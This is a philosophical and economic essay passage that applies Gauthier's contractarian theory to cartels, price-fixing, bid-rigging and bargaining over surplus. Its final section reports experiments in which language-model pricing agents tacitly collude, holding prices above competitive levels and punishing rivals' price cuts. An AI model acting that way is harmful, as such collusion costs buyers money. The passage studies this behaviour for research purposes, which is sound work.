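In his 1982 article on the competitive market, Gauthier distinguishes free-riders from parasites. A free-rider enjoys a benefit without paying for it but makes no one worse off, like a shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that others built. A parasite makes someone else worse off by shifting the cost of a benefit onto them, like a factory owner whose smoke other people have to breathe. Sellers who fix a price are parasites in this sense if doing so shifts a cost onto the buyers.

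The buyers pay more, but the extra 20 per unit is a payment above what the product cost to make, not a production cost that the sellers have shifted to someone else. Gauthier also thinks that a parasite forces people to interact with him "in a manner not of their choosing". People near the factory breathe its smoke whether or not they buy its goods, whereas someone who finds 60 too expensive can keep her money. In these respects, the higher price is a worse offer rather than a cost imposed on her.

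Economists call an effect on other people that works only through prices a pecuniary externality. If a family moves to a town and bids up the rents, other tenants lose and landlords gain. Gauthier's definition of an externality does not distinguish these effects from others. But if harming others through prices always made someone a parasite, competition would be parasitic too. For example, when B cuts its price to 40 and A stays at 60, A loses the 800 it earned under the pact.

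The proviso distinguishes B's price cut from parasitism quite well. Without B, A would have earned 1,600 as a monopolist, so B's presence leaves A worse off. But B would also have earned 1,600 without A, and it now earns 1,200. Like the upstream fisher, B therefore harms A without benefiting from A's presence, so the price cut is permissible.

Economists usually see no reason to correct pecuniary externalities in a competitive market, because one person's loss is another's gain. The sellers cannot rely on that reasoning, since the buyers lose more from the pact than the sellers gain. This gives economists a good objection to the pact, but the proviso does not forbid waste. Even the people who stop buying at a price of 60 are no worse off than they would be if the sellers did not exist.

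Gauthier's article may offer the buyers a better complaint. He points out that people sometimes freely accept unfavorable terms because they have no better alternative. A slave might prefer slavery to living entirely alone, but she would not benefit in proportion to what she contributed. In a perfectly competitive market, by contrast, each person's return equals his or her contribution. Buyers who pay 60 because nobody sells for less are much better off than slaves, but they too have accepted poor terms because they had no better alternative.

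The sellers could compare their profit to the salary of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, another of Gauthier's examples. Because nobody else could play as he did, Gretzky's salary included rent, a payment beyond what it took to bring his talents to the market. Gauthier doubts that this rent needs moral correction, though he leaves rent as "unfinished business". The cartel's extra profit is also more than the sellers need to supply the product. But nobody caused the scarcity of Gretzky's talent, whereas the sellers make their product scarce by agreeing on a price at which they sell 20 fewer units. This difference is a reason to tolerate his rent and not their profit, but it depends on an ideal of fair returns that goes beyond the proviso.

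### Driving out a rival seller

Cartels sometimes harm other sellers as well as buyers. A seller outside the cartel can benefit from the members' restraint by charging slightly less than the cartel's price without restricting its own output. The members may then try to get rid of that seller.

*Monopolization Conduct by Cartels* (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) examines 47 European Commission decisions on industrial cartels from 2000 to 2010. In 43 of these cases there were sellers outside the cartel, and in 15 of the 43 (35 percent) there was evidence that the cartel had acted against those sellers. The share was 19 percent among cartels that showed signs of frequent bargaining problems or persistent cheating, and 50 percent among the others. These figures are rough because the Commission was trying to prove agreements between members and may not have recorded every action against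 outsiders, and because the researchers had to judge which cartels had internal trouble.

Suppose a third seller, C, charges 40 while A and B charge 60. C earns 1,200, and A and B earn nothing. A and B then spend 100 sabotaging C's plant, C closes, and they share 1,500. Without A and B, C would have earned 1,600. With only one of them in the market, C would have earned at least 600, unless that seller had sabotaged the plant by itself. Without the pact or the sabotage, all three would have charged 40 and earned 400 each. By any of these comparisons, A and B have worsened C's situation.

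They have not violated the proviso, because a violation requires that they also better their own situation through interacting with C. They now share 1,500, but would have shared 1,600 if C had never existed.

The same is true in Grinberg and colleagues' model of exclusion. In one numerical example, two cartel members with equal market shares are each worth 4.75 without an outside seller and 2.98 with one, where 1 is the industry's monopoly profit in a period of normal demand. Together they would pay up to about 3.5 to eliminate the outsider. Whatever they pay, they end up with less than the 9.5 they would have had if there had never been an outsider.

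Gauthier would surely deny that his exception excuses the sabotage, even though it might seem to. C's competition leaves A and B worse off than they would be without C, and they wrecked its plant to prevent that. He argues that the proviso gives people exclusive rights to use their own powers, and a right to the effects of their labor. But in the passage that Hubin and Lambeth quote, his argument for the exclusive right to one's powers relies on the fact that using someone else's powers betters the user's situation. That argument is much stronger against someone who seizes C's output than against someone who destroys C's plant. To condemn the sabotage clearly, he seems to need a further rule against destroying what other people have built.

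The proviso clearly forbids a cartel from extorting money from a rival. If A and B threaten to wreck C's plant unless C pays them, they gain money they would not have had in C's absence, and C loses it. A real case described by Grinberg and colleagues is less clear. The members of a European cartel in carbon and graphite products agreed to refuse graphite to a rival called EKL and to undercut it with all its customers. Refusing to supply EKL did not worsen its situation by Gauthier's measure, because it would not have had the members' graphite in their absence either. Taking its customers did worsen its situation, but ordinary competitors do that too. One of the members, SGL, eventually took EKL over. If the campaign let SGL pay less than the business was worth, SGL gained from what EKL had built, at the expense of EKL's owners, and the proviso forbids that.

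Driving out a rival can also give the buyers a complaint under the proviso that they would not have against a simple price pact. Suppose C is a cooperative that would charge 40 even without competitors. The buyers would have a surplus of 1,800 without A and B, but only 800 after A and B close C down. A and B profit from the buyers while leaving them 1,000 worse off than they would be if A and B were absent, which violates the proviso by Gauthier's own measure. But if C would have charged 60 once it was alone, the buyers would have had 800 either way, and the proviso would not protect them.

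A cartel can deprive buyers of an alternative supplier without harming that supplier. Grinberg and colleagues recount that in 1993 the vitamin makers Roche and BASF discovered that an American producer, Coors, could make more vitamin B2 than they had thought. To keep Coors from exporting its surplus, they agreed that Roche would buy 155 tonnes from it, half of Coors's capacity. Coors presumably welcomed the sale. Whether the proviso protected the buyers depends on how much Coors would have sold them, and at what price, if Roche and BASF had not existed.

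Bid-rigging does not necessarily violate the proviso either. If every bidder colludes, a town may pay too much for a bridge but still value it at more than it paid, and without the bidders it would have no bridge. The bidders would violate the proviso if they scared away another builder who would have charged the town less even in their absence.

Self-interested people may not always have reason to respect the proviso, even where it applies. As Torek explains, Gauthier thinks accepting the proviso is rational only insofar as one expects to cooperate beneficially with others. A and B expect to keep selling to the buyers, but they don't expect to cooperate with a rival they are trying to put out of business.

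## Whether an agreement that included the buyers would ban cartels

A stronger contractarian reply to the cartel is to bring the buyers into the bargain, as Gauthier does when he presents morality as the object of a universal agreement. At a price of 60, profits and buyers' surplus add up to 2,400. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of 20, the sellers would make no profit, but the buyers would have a surplus of 3,200. The cartel therefore wastes 800, and with a suitable payment from buyers to sellers, everyone would be better off at 20 than at 60. Rational people choosing rules for a market would presumably ban cartels to avoid this loss.

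This reply fits Gauthier's view that people need moral constraints only where the equilibrium is not optimal. If buyers count as well as sellers, competition at cost is both an equilibrium and an optimum, so the sellers need no pact to improve on it. Gauthier also asked what could entitle people who benefit from interference in such a market to gains "taken at the expense of their fellows". He was discussing limits on economic liberty, but a cartel also interferes with the market.

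### Heath's case for making sellers compete

The philosopher Joseph Heath develops this idea into an ethic for business in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007). He agrees that competing sellers face a collective action problem, and adds that antitrust law is designed to keep them from solving it. He compares the sellers to the British college runners in the film *Chariots of Fire*, who share an unspoken norm against training hard because the most talented runner will win whether they all train or none of them does. When an outsider trains hard anyway, they pressure him to stop. The norm saves the runners effort, but it also means spectators see slower races.

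Heath considers competition healthy if it benefits other people more than it harms the competitors. Price competition passes this test in the example, because when the price falls from 60 to 20, the sellers lose 1,600 and the buyers gain 2,400. Heath thinks the information in competitive prices matters even more. A cartel's price makes a product look scarcer than it is, so investors put too much into making it and consumers switch to substitutes. Buyers who band together to hold a price down make the product look less scarce to suppliers than it is.

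Heath's later work calls this the market failures approach. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, summarize it as "Do not exploit market failures." A market failure here is an outcome that falls short of Pareto-optimality because some condition for perfect competition is missing. The approach allows firms to seek profit because doing so makes competitive markets efficient, so they should not seek it in ways that undermine that efficiency. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* notes that Heath counts cartelization among the behaviors that can lead to market failure. On this view, a firm should refuse the pact even where it is legal.

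Heath criticizes Gauthier for describing the market as free from morality, since no real market meets the conditions for perfect competition. But this is also a problem for a general ban on cartels. As Heath says, if one of the conditions fails anywhere in the economy, we can't presume that satisfying the others will make the outcome more efficient. Suppose each unit of the product causes pollution that costs other people 40. After subtracting that damage, the total is 800 at a price of 60, 600 at a price of 40 and nothing at a price of 20. The cartel's price of 60 is now the most efficient of the three, because it happens to equal the full cost of a unit to society.

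Heath would tell the sellers to cut their pollution as well as compete, since his rules for firms include minimizing negative externalities. Endörfer and Larue object that firms in real markets don't know enough to work out which conduct would be efficient. They add that if full efficiency is out of reach and Heath asks only that exchanges benefit both parties, his standard is too weak. Every sale at 60 benefits seller and buyer, so a cartel could meet that standard.

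Heath prefers efficiency to equality as a basis for business ethics, partly because a change that benefits everyone need not create opponents. Ending a cartel makes the sellers worse off, so they will oppose it unless somebody compensates them.

### Who pays to end the cartel

How much the sellers can demand depends on what each party gets if bargaining fails. If the fallback is the cartel, the sellers will not accept less than 1,600 to give it up, and the buyers would pay at most 2,400. If the fallback is competition at cost, the buyers already have 3,200 and owe the sellers nothing. Sellers who wanted a cartel would then have to offer the buyers at least 2,400 for their consent, which is more than the 1,600 the cartel would earn.

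Another possibility is that there would be no trade at all. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (1988) describes the surplus that Gauthier's theory divides as the benefit of cooperation beyond what people could have produced without interacting. If the buyers and sellers never interacted, nobody would make or buy the product, so the whole 3,200 would be open to bargaining.

Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession gives a different result for each fallback. Suppose the sellers bargain as one party and the buyers as another, and each side may claim everything beyond what the other side would have without an agreement. If they can pay each other freely, they will agree on a price of 20, and the rule will divide the gain equally.

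| Fallback | Sellers before | Buyers before | Gain to divide | Sellers after | Buyers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel at 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Competition at 40 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 200 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Competition at 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If the fallback is the cartel, forming it makes the sellers richer. If the fallback is no trade, the agreement ends the waste and gives all of the saving to the buyers, but the sellers still receive as much as the cartel earned.

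Thousands of buyers would have trouble organizing a lump-sum payment. If money can move only through the price, a cartel fallback leaves the price at 60, because any reduction would hurt the sellers. With no trade as the fallback, the most the sellers can claim is 1,600, which they would earn at a price of 60, and the most the buyers can claim is 3,200, which they would get at a price of 20. The concession rule then selects the price P at which both sides receive the same fraction of their claims:

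(P − 20)(100 − P) / 1,600 = ½(100 − P)² / 3,200.

The solution is a price of 36, which gives the sellers 1,024 and the buyers 2,048, or 64 percent of the most each side could get. This agreement would rule out the cartel's higher price, but it would still fix a price, so it would have to stop the sellers from undercutting each other.

Gauthier needs a way to choose among these fallbacks. He uses the proviso to decide what people may bring to the bargain. But a simple price pact does not seem to violate the proviso, so the cartel could still be the fallback.

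Gauthier's 1982 article suggests another reason not to let the sellers charge for ending the cartel. He says that a factory owner who pollutes the air remains a parasite even if the neighbors pay him to stop, because he is then making them pay for him to dispose of his waste another way. Sellers who demand 1,600 to dissolve a cartel look rather similar. The buyers would still have to show that a high price harms them as smoke does, even though they are free to refuse the product.

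A better argument for the competitive fallback is that a cartel is a product of cooperation. If the fallback is what happens when nobody cooperates, the sellers would have no cartel and would compete. But sellers who fail to agree with the buyers can still agree with each other. The economist John Harsanyi thought that a general agreement should reflect the alliances and conflicts that would emerge among smaller groups without it. Under that approach, if the sellers would form a cartel without a general agreement, the cartel is the fallback.

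### Sellers who are also buyers

So far the sellers and the buyers have been separate groups. In a universal agreement, though, most people would be both, since someone who owns shares in one firm buys products from many others. Such a person might accept lower profits in return for lower prices.

Suppose a person receives a share s of the sellers' profits and makes a share b of the purchases, and buyers' losses are proportional to what they buy. Raising the price from 40 to 60 brings her 400s in profit and costs her 1,000b, so she prefers the cartel if s is more than 2.5 times b. Someone who makes 1 percent of the purchases would need to own more than 2.5 percent of the sellers to prefer it. If the alternative is a price of 20, the cartel brings her 1,600s and costs her 2,400b, so she prefers it if s is more than 1.5 times b.

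A wealthy minority can be above the threshold, though not everyone can. If a tenth of the population owns 80 percent of the sellers and makes 20 percent of the purchases, raising the price from 40 to 60 earns this group 320 in extra profit and costs it 200 as buyers, for a net gain of 120. Everyone else loses 720. Even if the cartel is the fallback, the majority could now compensate the minority for a return to a price of 40 by paying it 120, much less than the 400 in profit that the sellers would give up.

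The case for a ban becomes stronger when the agreement covers many markets. Esposito and Pessina, in *How the Consumer Welfare Standard Solves the Monopoly Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that each person would like to be a monopolist while other sellers compete. They think self-interested people would therefore settle on a rule that puts consumers first in every market.

Suppose there are ten markets like the one in the example, all with a price of 40. The owners in each trade receive all of that trade's profits and make a tenth of the purchases in every market. If one trade fixes its price at 60, its owners gain 400 in profit and lose 100 as buyers, so they are 300 better off. If all ten trades do the same, the owners in each still gain 400 in profit, but they lose 1,000 as buyers and end up 600 worse off. Colluding benefits each trade whatever the others do, but all ten are better off if none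 colludes than if all do.

The trades now face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means not fixing prices. This gives a self-interested seller a reason to accept a ban on price-fixing, even if she doesn't care about the buyers. Contractarians probably have no better argument against cartels. But a delegate instructed only to maximize its firm's profit would miss this argument, because it would count the 400 and ignore what the firm's owners lose as buyers elsewhere.

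The argument assumes that everyone is in roughly the same position. Esposito and Pessina use a model with two people, each the only producer of something the other consumes. Real owners differ much more. A person with large holdings in all ten trades who buys little from any of them would be better off if every market had a cartel. Foreign owners of an exporting firm who never buy its product would be better off if their own trade were exempt from the ban. Such people would agree to the ban only if competition were the fallback or if somebody paid them.

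### One seller, two sellers or a cartel

The buyers might also dispute treating the sellers as a single party, since the two sellers act as one only because they have a pact. Suppose each seller bargains separately, the buyers still act as one, and no one trades if bargaining fails. Each seller can supply the whole market at a cost of 20 per unit, so the buyers can create a surplus of 3,200 by dealing with either one, and adding the second seller doesn't increase it.

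Game theorists have several ways of dividing a surplus like this. One is the core, the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by leaving and dealing only among themselves. Suppose someone proposed giving A 100. The buyers and B would have 3,100 between them, but could have the full 3,200 if they left A out. A therefore gets nothing in the core, and by the same argument B gets nothing either. The only division in the core gives the buyers all 3,200, which is also what they get when the sellers compete at cost.

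The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, usually gives the sellers something. Each party gets the amount it adds to the total when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the parties could arrive one at a time. Three parties can arrive in six orders. A seller adds 3,200 only when it arrives second, after the buyers, which happens in one of the six orders, so each seller gets 3,200/6, or about 533. The buyers add 3,200 in the four orders where they don't arrive first, so they get about 2,133.

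If the sellers merge, or if everyone treats their cartel as one party, the surplus requires both parties, so the Shapley value gives each 1,600. The merger raises the sellers' joint share from 1,067 to 1,600, although it adds nothing to what they can produce. The core now allows any division of the surplus, from nothing for the sellers to all of it.

Under Gauthier's concession rule, the result depends on what each party may claim. If a party may claim everything beyond the other parties' fallbacks, A, B and the buyers can each claim 3,200, and each gets a third. If a party may claim only what the group would lose without it, the sellers can claim nothing, because either could replace the other, and the buyers get everything. Both readings give the same claims when only two parties bargain, so the choice between them made no difference when the sellers were bargaining only with each other.

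| Treatment of the sellers | Sellers together | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, core | 0 | 3,200 |
| Separate, Shapley value | 1,067 | 2,133 |
| Separate, concession rule, each party claims the whole surplus | 2,133 | 1,067 |
| Separate, concession rule, each party claims only what it adds | 0 | 3,200 |
| Merged, Shapley value or concession rule | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Sellers who may each claim the whole surplus should bargain separately, since merging would cost them 533. If each may claim only what she adds, they should merge. Gauthier's praise for the competitive market supports the narrower claim. He thinks such a market is impartial because each person's income equals what she adds to the total. When two sellers are interchangeable, neither adds anything. On that reading, a universal agreement would give the buyers the competitive price, as long as it did not recognize the cartel as a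 party.

The way the parties are counted matters even if money moves only through the price. When the sellers were one party and the buyers another, the concession rule gave a price of 36. If the two sellers count separately and each may claim up to 1,600, the price rises to about 47. If the buyers also count separately, it falls almost to cost. Suppose each unit goes to a different buyer and one of them values it at only 21. This buyer gains nothing at a price of 21 or more, so a rule that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible must keep the price below 21.

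Koons treats defining fairness as a coordination problem. He points out that the disposition to insist on a fair share has infinitely many versions, one for each conception of fairness. Two agents could both refuse unfair terms and still disagree about whether the fair price is 20, 36 or 47. All three are below 60, so if no trade is the fallback, the buyers have a good case against the cartel's price but a weaker case for any particular replacement.

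### A bidding ring that wastes nothing

The argument that collusion should be banned because it wastes surplus does not apply to collusion that only transfers it. Suppose a seller auctions a painting that she would rather keep than sell for less than 30. One bidder values it at 100 and another at 80. In an ordinary ascending auction, the second bidder drops out at 80, and the first wins and pays about that much. If the two form a ring, the second stays silent and the first gets the painting for the reserve price of 30. The ring gains about 50, which its members can share, and the seller loses the same amount.

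The painting goes to the person who values it most with or without the ring, so the total surplus is the same. No payment could make everyone better off without the ring, because the bidders would want at least 50 to give it up and the seller would pay at most 50. The parties to a universal agreement therefore could not reject the ring as suboptimal.

Endörfer and Larue raise a more general version of this problem for Heath. In their example, a change in fashion ruins Ann, who grows red apples, and enriches Bob, who grows blue ones. The outcomes before and after the change are both efficient, so a theory concerned only with efficiency gives no reason to object to Ann's loss. The bidders conspired against the seller, while nobody conspired against Ann, yet efficiency alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Heath could answer that the ring relies on market power, which is absent from a perfectly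 competitive market. That would bring the ring under his rule, but the rule is meant to prevent inefficiency, and the ring causes none.

Heath's point about price signals gives him a better answer. If sellers expect rings, some will stop bringing things to auction. Suppose the painting is worthless until the seller spends 50 restoring it. If she expects to receive 30, she will not restore it, and the 50 of surplus from the sale is lost. Rings can therefore be wasteful in the long run. But a more careful ring that always paid 51 would keep her selling and take nearly all of the surplus without wasting any.

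A rule that subordinates producers to consumers, as Esposito and Pessina's does, does not help the seller either. The bidders are the consumers in this market, so applying the rule literally would favor the ring.

The seller does better by appealing to a fair division. If no sale is the fallback, selling the painting creates a surplus of 70, the difference between 100 and her reserve of 30. If the ring counts as one party, the concession rule splits this surplus equally and sets the price at 65. If the bidders count separately, the Shapley value gives the seller about 43 of the surplus, for a price of about 73. Every division in the core gives her a price of at least 80. All of these prices are well above 30, but if the ring is the fallback, the seller again has nothing to gain by bargaining.

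*A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation* (Montero Garcia, 1998) analyzes a seller and two potential buyers who value a good differently and can form coalitions before they bargain. In equilibrium, each of the three possible pairs forms with probability one third, however strong or weak its members are, and the expected payoffs equal the Shapley value of a related game. The two buyers therefore join forces only a third of the time, and otherwise the seller allies with one of them. The chance of such an alliance protects the seller, and the members of a lasting ring would take care to remove it.

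Cartels of sellers can also avoid waste. Suppose A's and B's delegates knew the most that each buyer would pay for each unit and charged exactly that. They would sell all 80 units that are worth at least 20 to someone. The sellers would make 3,200 and the buyers would get no surplus. This cartel would be as efficient as perfect competition, but worse for the buyers than a cartel that charged everyone 60. The objection that cartels are wasteful therefore gets weaker as delegates learn more about the buyers.

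### A general rule against a private promise

Suppose the ten trades have accepted a ban on price-fixing, and A and B, both constrained maximizers, then promise each other to charge 60. A's owners benefit from the ban, since they would be 600 worse off if every trade colluded. They would also benefit from their pact with B, but A cannot keep both agreements.

Gauthier can say that a constrained maximizer is committed only to fair and nearly optimal arrangements, and that the pact is neither when everyone is counted. A's promise to B would then be void, like a promise to sell B a house that A has already sold to someone else. This is plausible if A really accepted the ban first. But Gauthier's universal agreement is hypothetical, whereas A actually made a promise to B.

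Ripstein (1989), in *Gauthier's Liberal Individual*, considers the philosopher David Copp's suggestion that Gauthier's argument is addressed to rational agents in the circumstances it describes. Ripstein replies that actual circumstances are different, so an actual rational agent has no reason to take an interest in the ideal contract. A seller could accept every calculation about the universal agreement and still ask why it should matter to her.

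The reply is stronger where people follow the ban, because the seller then benefits every day from other trades' restraint. If the nine other trades discovered the pact and started fixing their own prices, A's and B's owners would go from 300 better off to 600 worse off. That is a good reason to keep the ban, but only if the other trades would notice a breach and respond. A and B can see each other's prices and reward each other immediately. Ripstein mentions an example from Jean Hampton, who wrote on Hobbes, of gang leaders who keep discipline by offering spoils and threatening punishment, without appealing to morality. A price pact can hold together in much the same way, so sellers may keep the smaller agreement and break the more inclusive one unless somebody enforces the ban.

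Even the most inclusive agreement would leave some people out. A buyer who can pay 45 has a place in it, because selling her a unit that costs 20 creates a surplus of 25. At the cartel's price she buys nothing, and a ban that restored competition at cost would give her the whole 25. Someone who can pay only 15 adds nothing to the surplus, because a unit costs more to make than she can pay. If the product is a medicine, she may need it more than anyone else, but she could not afford it at the competitive price either. Ripstein quotes Gauthier as accepting that a rich man may feast while a poor woman "starves at his gate".

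A cartel can also harm people who would never have bought from it. If a charity hospital has to pay 60 for supplies instead of 20, it may treat fewer patients. Those patients have no money to offer the sellers and no purchases to withhold, so they would depend on the hospital to bargain for them out of concern for their welfare. Gauthier wants moral constraints to hold among people who take no interest in one another's interests, and among such people nobody would bargain for the patients.

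## High prices without communication between AI sellers

Two delegates can keep the price at 60 without promising each other anything, as long as each would lose more later by cutting its price than it would gain now. Such tacit collusion requires them to give enough weight to future profits but requires no special disposition.

### How a threat sustains the price

Suppose the two sellers set prices every day and the market has no last day. Each charges 60 until either seller has charged 40, then charges 40 forever. Let δ be the sellers' discount factor, the value today of a profit of 1 tomorrow.

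A seller that keeps charging 60 earns 800 every day, worth 800/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts its price earns 1,200 today and 600 on every later day, worth 1,200 + 600δ/(1 − δ). Charging 60 pays at least as well if

800 ≥ 1,200(1 − δ) + 600δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ (1,200 − 800)/(1,200 − 600) = 2/3. The threat is credible, because once one seller charges 40 forever, the other's best reply is also 40.

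*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same condition for a more general market and stresses that both sellers must meet it. Sellers who can change prices every day can usually meet it easily. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a profit must be more than four years away to lose a third of its value, so the threat works unless the rival takes that long to respond. Extra sellers make the condition harder to meet, because each gets a smaller share of the pact's profit while a seller who cheats still takes the whole market. With n sellers, the threshold in the example is (3n − 4)/(3n − 3), or 5/6 for three sellers and 11/12 for five.

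The threshold also rises if a price cut might go unnoticed. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, δ must be at least 400/(400 + 200ρ), by Keppo and colleagues' second result. The threshold is 0.8 if the rival notices half of all cuts. If it never notices any, the threshold is 1, and no amount of patience is enough.

Repetition therefore produces much of the cooperation that Gauthier attributed to constrained maximization. The disposition still matters when the sellers know which round is the last, when a price cut would stay hidden, or when one of the sellers cares too little about the future. In these cases, a straightforward maximizer charges 40, while a constrained maximizer that expects its rival to cooperate still charges 60.

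The condition shows only that a price of 60 can last. Charging 40 every day is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, so sellers who cannot talk need a way to reach the higher price. Economists have been testing whether software finds a way to do this.

### From trial and error to language models

The early experiments used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated value of each price after each combination of last period's prices. It usually picks the price with the highest value, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table with the result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts, and then returned to the high price. Tran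 and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained Q-learners in the same market and forced one of them to undercut the other. The other responded in the next period with a price cut 1.3 times as large, and the undercutting lost money.

Some economists think that such results occur because the programs experiment too little, not because they coordinate. Q-learners also need a lot of training. Keppo and colleagues stop training theirs only when the programs' choices have not changed for 100,000 periods, and no shop could train a program on real customers for that long.

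There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations. Lee reports that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Better demand estimates would probably have raised a lone adopter's margins too, so the pattern fits tacit collusion. But margins can't show how a station's software would have responded to a price cut.

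Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last revised August 2026) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two competing firms would charge 1.47, and a monopolist owning both would charge 1.92. The agents saw past prices, their own sales and profits, and their own notes. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or who set the rival's price.

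Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt warned the agent not to undermine profitability, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they repeated the experiment with the first prompt in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the average price was 1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) finds that writing a regulator into the prompt lowers such prices, but not to the competitive level.

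The wording of a firm's prompt can therefore cost its buyers money even if the firm never meant to collude. Wording also mattered in auctions with two bidders who valued the item equally, where competition should have driven bids up to the item's full value. When the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder kept an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense. That profit was only 0.6 percent when the reminder was that higher bids win more often.

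Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices were high. They rewound their runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its next price. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These effects are small next to a monopoly markup of 0.92, but they show that the notes influence the price. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival lowered its own, which Fish and colleagues interpret as a system of rewards and punishments.

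### Patience, information and numbers

Keppo and colleagues tested the discount-factor condition by writing a discount factor into each agent's prompt. Patient sellers were given 0.95, and myopic sellers, which should maximize only the current period's profit, were given 0. The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each combination of sellers played ten times, for up to 1,000 periods each time.

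| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

The first two rows agree with the theory. The third agrees only partly, because the condition requires both sellers to be patient, and a pair with one myopic seller should have ended up at 1.47. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. Under the experiment's demand formula, the most profitable price against a rival charging 1.65 is about 1.55. The myopic agent therefore charged more than it should have under its instructions, and a threat of future punishment cannot explain that.

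Fish and colleagues also prompted agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which made almost no difference to the price. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. Preferring earlier profits is a much weaker instruction than ignoring the future, so the two findings can both be right.

The last two rows make competition look more effective than it was, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Lee uses the same demand formula and costs, and calculates a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers. The four sellers therefore charged about 23 percent above the competitive price, not 11 percent. For five sellers the formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31, so they charged about 15 percent above it. Prices did fall with the fourth and fifth seller, as theory predicts, but they stayed well above the competitive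 level.

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini and got more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and two myopic agents charged 1.05, barely more than cost. Both prices earn the sellers less than the monopoly price would. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also finds outcomes ranging from nearly the monopoly price to the competitive one, depending on how firms set up their agents.

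### Mixed markets and who collects

Real competitors may well buy their delegates from different companies. Lee studied markets of four sellers using cheap models from four providers: Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. He compared markets where all four sellers used the same model to markets that mixed models, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the sellers' profit above the competitive level, as a share of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Buyers' surplus would be 1.02 at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price.

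| Market | Share of cartel gain | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 0.57 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 0.81 |
| One of each | 2% | 0.98 |

Mixing models protected buyers in some markets and harmed them in others. Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models' average opening prices, and two Gemini sellers seem to have raised prices in a market they shared with DeepSeek. GPT's prices kept drifting, so only 11 of the 100 runs that included it reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. Most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons, and Lee relies on the overall pattern rather than on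 any single market.

In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers raised the price, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more from it. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers 87 percent of a full cartel share and the Gemini sellers 59 percent. Gauthier's rule of division would have given them equal shares, since the firms had identical costs and products. But sellers who exchange no messages cannot bargain over the division, and the Gemini sellers rarely responded to being undercut once prices had settled.

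Keppo and colleagues saw a different pattern when they paired a larger model with a smaller one. The larger model held a steady high price until the smaller one followed, then undercut it slightly, charging about 1.75 to the smaller model's 1.80. In both experiments, the seller with the slightly lower price did better, whether or not it had led prices up.

### What happens after a price cut

Prices and profits alone cannot show why sellers keep prices high. So Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared what its rival did next in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws as far as possible, so a difference in the rival's behavior should come from the cut. They calculated that a rival that cared only about current profit would match about a third of the cut, so only a clearly larger response counts as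 punishment.

Tran and Yu trained several of their agents from copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded prices that earned more. One version trained against copies of itself, another against a tit-for-tat rival that copied its last price, and a third against a rival that often cut its price. The table shows the results of pairing each agent with a copy of itself. On the price index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

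| Agent | Price index | Rival's response per unit of cut | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen, untrained | 13.1 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen, trained against copies | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen, trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen, trained against a cheat | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

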